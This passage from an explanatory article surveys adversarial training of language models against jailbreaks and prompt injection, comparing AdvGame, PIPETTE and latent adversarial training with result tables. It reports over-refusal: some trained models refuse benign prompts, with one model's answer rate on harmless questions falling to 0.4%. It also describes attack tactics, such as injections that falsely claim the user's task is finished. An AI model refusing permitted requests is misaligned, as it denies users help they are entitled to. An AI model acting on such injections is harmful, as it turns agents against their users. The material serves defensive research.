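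A zero-sum guarantee covers attackers with any motive, but an equilibrium of the new game doesn't cover an attacker who wants the defender to produce gibberish, for instance to disable a customer-service system.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways. A judge checks whether each version keeps the original intent.
2. The defender writes two replies to each version that passes.
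3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair by the defender's goal.
4. The judge compares the two versions by the attacker's goal, using the better reply to each.
5. Both models learn to make their preferred texts more likely.

Paulus and colleagues ask the judge to choose between two texts because language models are better at such comparisons than at giving consistent scores. Let *o* be the probability that the defender in training gives the preferred reply, divided by the probability that it gives the rejected one, and let *o*_ref be the same odds for the original model. The defender minimises

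$$\ln\Bigl(1+\bigl(o_{\text{ref}}/o\bigr)^{\beta}\Bigr).$$

Before training, the two odds are equal, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls as training shifts the odds towards the preferred reply. The constant *β* (0.1 here) controls how far the model may move from the original. If the judge prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one 73% of the time, the best policy multiplies the original odds in favour of the safe reply by about 21,000, which makes unsafe replies rare but still possible, even at equilibrium.

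Paulus and colleagues say the game has a unique equilibrium because the defender's best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. But in their argument, the defender sees the original request and its label, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker can turn a harmful request and a benign one into the same ambiguous question about drug doses. The defender's best reply then depends on how often each request leads to that question, which the attacker controls. The same problem arises with images when an attacker moves images from two classes to the same point.

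The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise prompts after each failure. GCG uses the defender's gradients to choose tokens and often produces unreadable strings.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: original / self-play / AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original / self-play / AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 31.6% / 16.8% / 4.7% | 25.0% / 14.9% / 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, fixed attacks | 69.6% / 41.1% / 8.5% | 58.6% / 11.5% / 6.4% |
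| PAIR | 45.0% / 37.2% / 7.2% | 42.5% / 23.7% / 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% / 40.3% / 10.0% | 49.0% / 34.5% / 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% / 23.4% / 25.3% | 42.8% / 25.3% / 24.4% |
| Suspicious-looking benign prompts answered | 100% / 98.4% / 94.4% | 98.8% / 72.8% / 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard, a test of usefulness | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |

AdvGame greatly reduced the success of attacks in readable language. Both models scored higher on Arena-Hard after training, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. However, the Llama model refused about 30% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. Against GCG, an attack that adds unreadable strings to prompts, AdvGame did no better than self-play on Qwen and barely better on Llama. Paulus and colleagues chose to train only against natural-language attacks, so unreadable strings were outside the attacker's strategy set. They suggest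 filtering such strings separately.

The Llama comparison may understate how well self-play works. Paulus and colleagues trained the self-play baseline themselves with the public code, and it answered 72.8% of the benign prompts. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their own version, though the two groups used different judges.

Nor do the results show that the new objectives explain AdvGame's lead. On Qwen, Paulus and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time:

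| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of parameters over time | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The full method generates its training texts with slowly changing averages of the two models' parameters. Removing this averaging worsened results far more than stopping the attacker from improving. Another version kept the separate models and swapped goals but used numerical scores and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which is closer to Self-RedTeam. Attacks on this version succeeded on 14.9% of HarmBench and 22.3% of WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for self-play. The new game may therefore help, but much of the improvement seems to come from a better training method.

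### More attacks, weaker defence

Many developers train the two sides in turn. They run an attack tool against a fixed model, then retrain the model on every attack that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks leads to a safer model.

RL-Hammer and PISmith both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282.

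He and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested it on 40 other tasks with three new attacks. They counted hijackings under whichever attack did best overall. The model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, and the other model failed on 11. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. The last column of the table is for their own attack tool.

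| Hijacked tasks out of 40 | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even a difference as large as 19 against 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally vulnerable. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is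 weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools repeat a few techniques. For example, a tool that learns to hijack the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished can earn its reward by using that claim everywhere. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by the randomness of the text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

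In game theory terms, one reliable tactic is a best response to a model that never changes, so the attacker gains nothing by mixing it with others. In the spam game, the spammer has to mix only because the provider would otherwise adapt. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender was learning too.

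To measure variety, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, then reduced these descriptions to a list of basic techniques. Another language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. These results fit the proposed cause, but He and colleagues haven't checked the scores against human judgement and don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

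### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE gives its attack tool a bonus of 1 − *E* for each successful attack, where *E* is how well the techniques already on the list explain the attack. An attack with *E* = 0.9 gets a bonus of only 0.1, however original its wording, while one with *E* = 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets no bonus, so the tool isn't rewarded for strange but useless text. PIPETTE regularly adds new techniques to the list and keeps the old ones, so the tool can't get another bonus by going back to an earlier technique.

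The score on unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the fewest hijackings in all four cases. PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either rival (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so He and colleagues can't attribute the whole improvement to variety.

Supervised training gave the fewest hijackings but made the agents less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and 29.9% afterwards. PIPETTE therefore trains the defender differently, teaching it to check incoming data for instructions and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's request. PIPETTE also rewards tokens that are more probable when the model has been told to ignore the injection than when it has been told to obey it. This gives more precise feedback than a single score for the whole task, which can't distinguish an agent that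 obeyed the attacker from one that gave up. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, up from 61.9%.

He and colleagues then tested the complete method against two attackers that revise their injections after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task. One searches a branching tree of revisions, and the other generates new injections from a varied set of earlier ones.

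| Hijacked tasks out of 40 | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 3 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

PIPETTE did better than Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, earlier defences that also retrain the model. The reduction on GPT-OSS-20B from 37 hijackings to 4 is much too large to be chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. Even with no hijackings in 40 tasks, the true rate on similar tasks could be as high as 7%. In the genetic search on Qwen3.6-27B, the agent also completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack, 90% instead of 97.5%.

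The attackers were persistent but not especially strong. They used a language model with only 4 billion parameters to write the injections, and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues had broken defences with similarly low reported rates by designing attacks for each one. PIPETTE also collects all its attacks from the original model and retrains only once, so it can't find weaknesses that the retraining creates. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work.

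### Perturbing the model's activations

A defender can avoid the search for text by attacking the numbers inside the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer. The intermediate results are called activations, and since they vary continuously, PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(\theta,\,h_\theta(x)+\delta,\,y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

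where *h*_*θ*(*x*) stands for the activations that the prompt *x* produces, and *y* is the desired reply, such as a refusal. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes a harmful reply likely, and the defender learns to refuse anyway. This brings back the perturbation budget ε, and one change to the activations may stand for many different wordings of an attack.

The budget is hard to choose because it doesn't correspond to any limit on what people can write. Some activations within the budget may be impossible to produce with text, while real prompts may produce others far outside it. Suppose the activation is a single number, 1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can move a harmful request down to −0.5, so the defender can refuse everything at or above −0.5 and still answer benign requests. With a budget of 2.5, the attacker can reach −1.5,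 and a defender who refuses every activation the attacker can reach must also refuse all benign requests. If no real prompt could move a harmful request below 0, even the smaller budget makes the defender more cautious than necessary.

Liu and colleagues found a severe form of this problem when they tested LLM-LAT, a version of latent adversarial training that Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2025. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful replies. But on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, the share of harmless questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After self-play, the models answered about 95% and 96%, but gave more harmful replies than with LLM-LAT. Liu and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and a smaller budget or more training on harmless questions might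 have given LLM-LAT a better balance.
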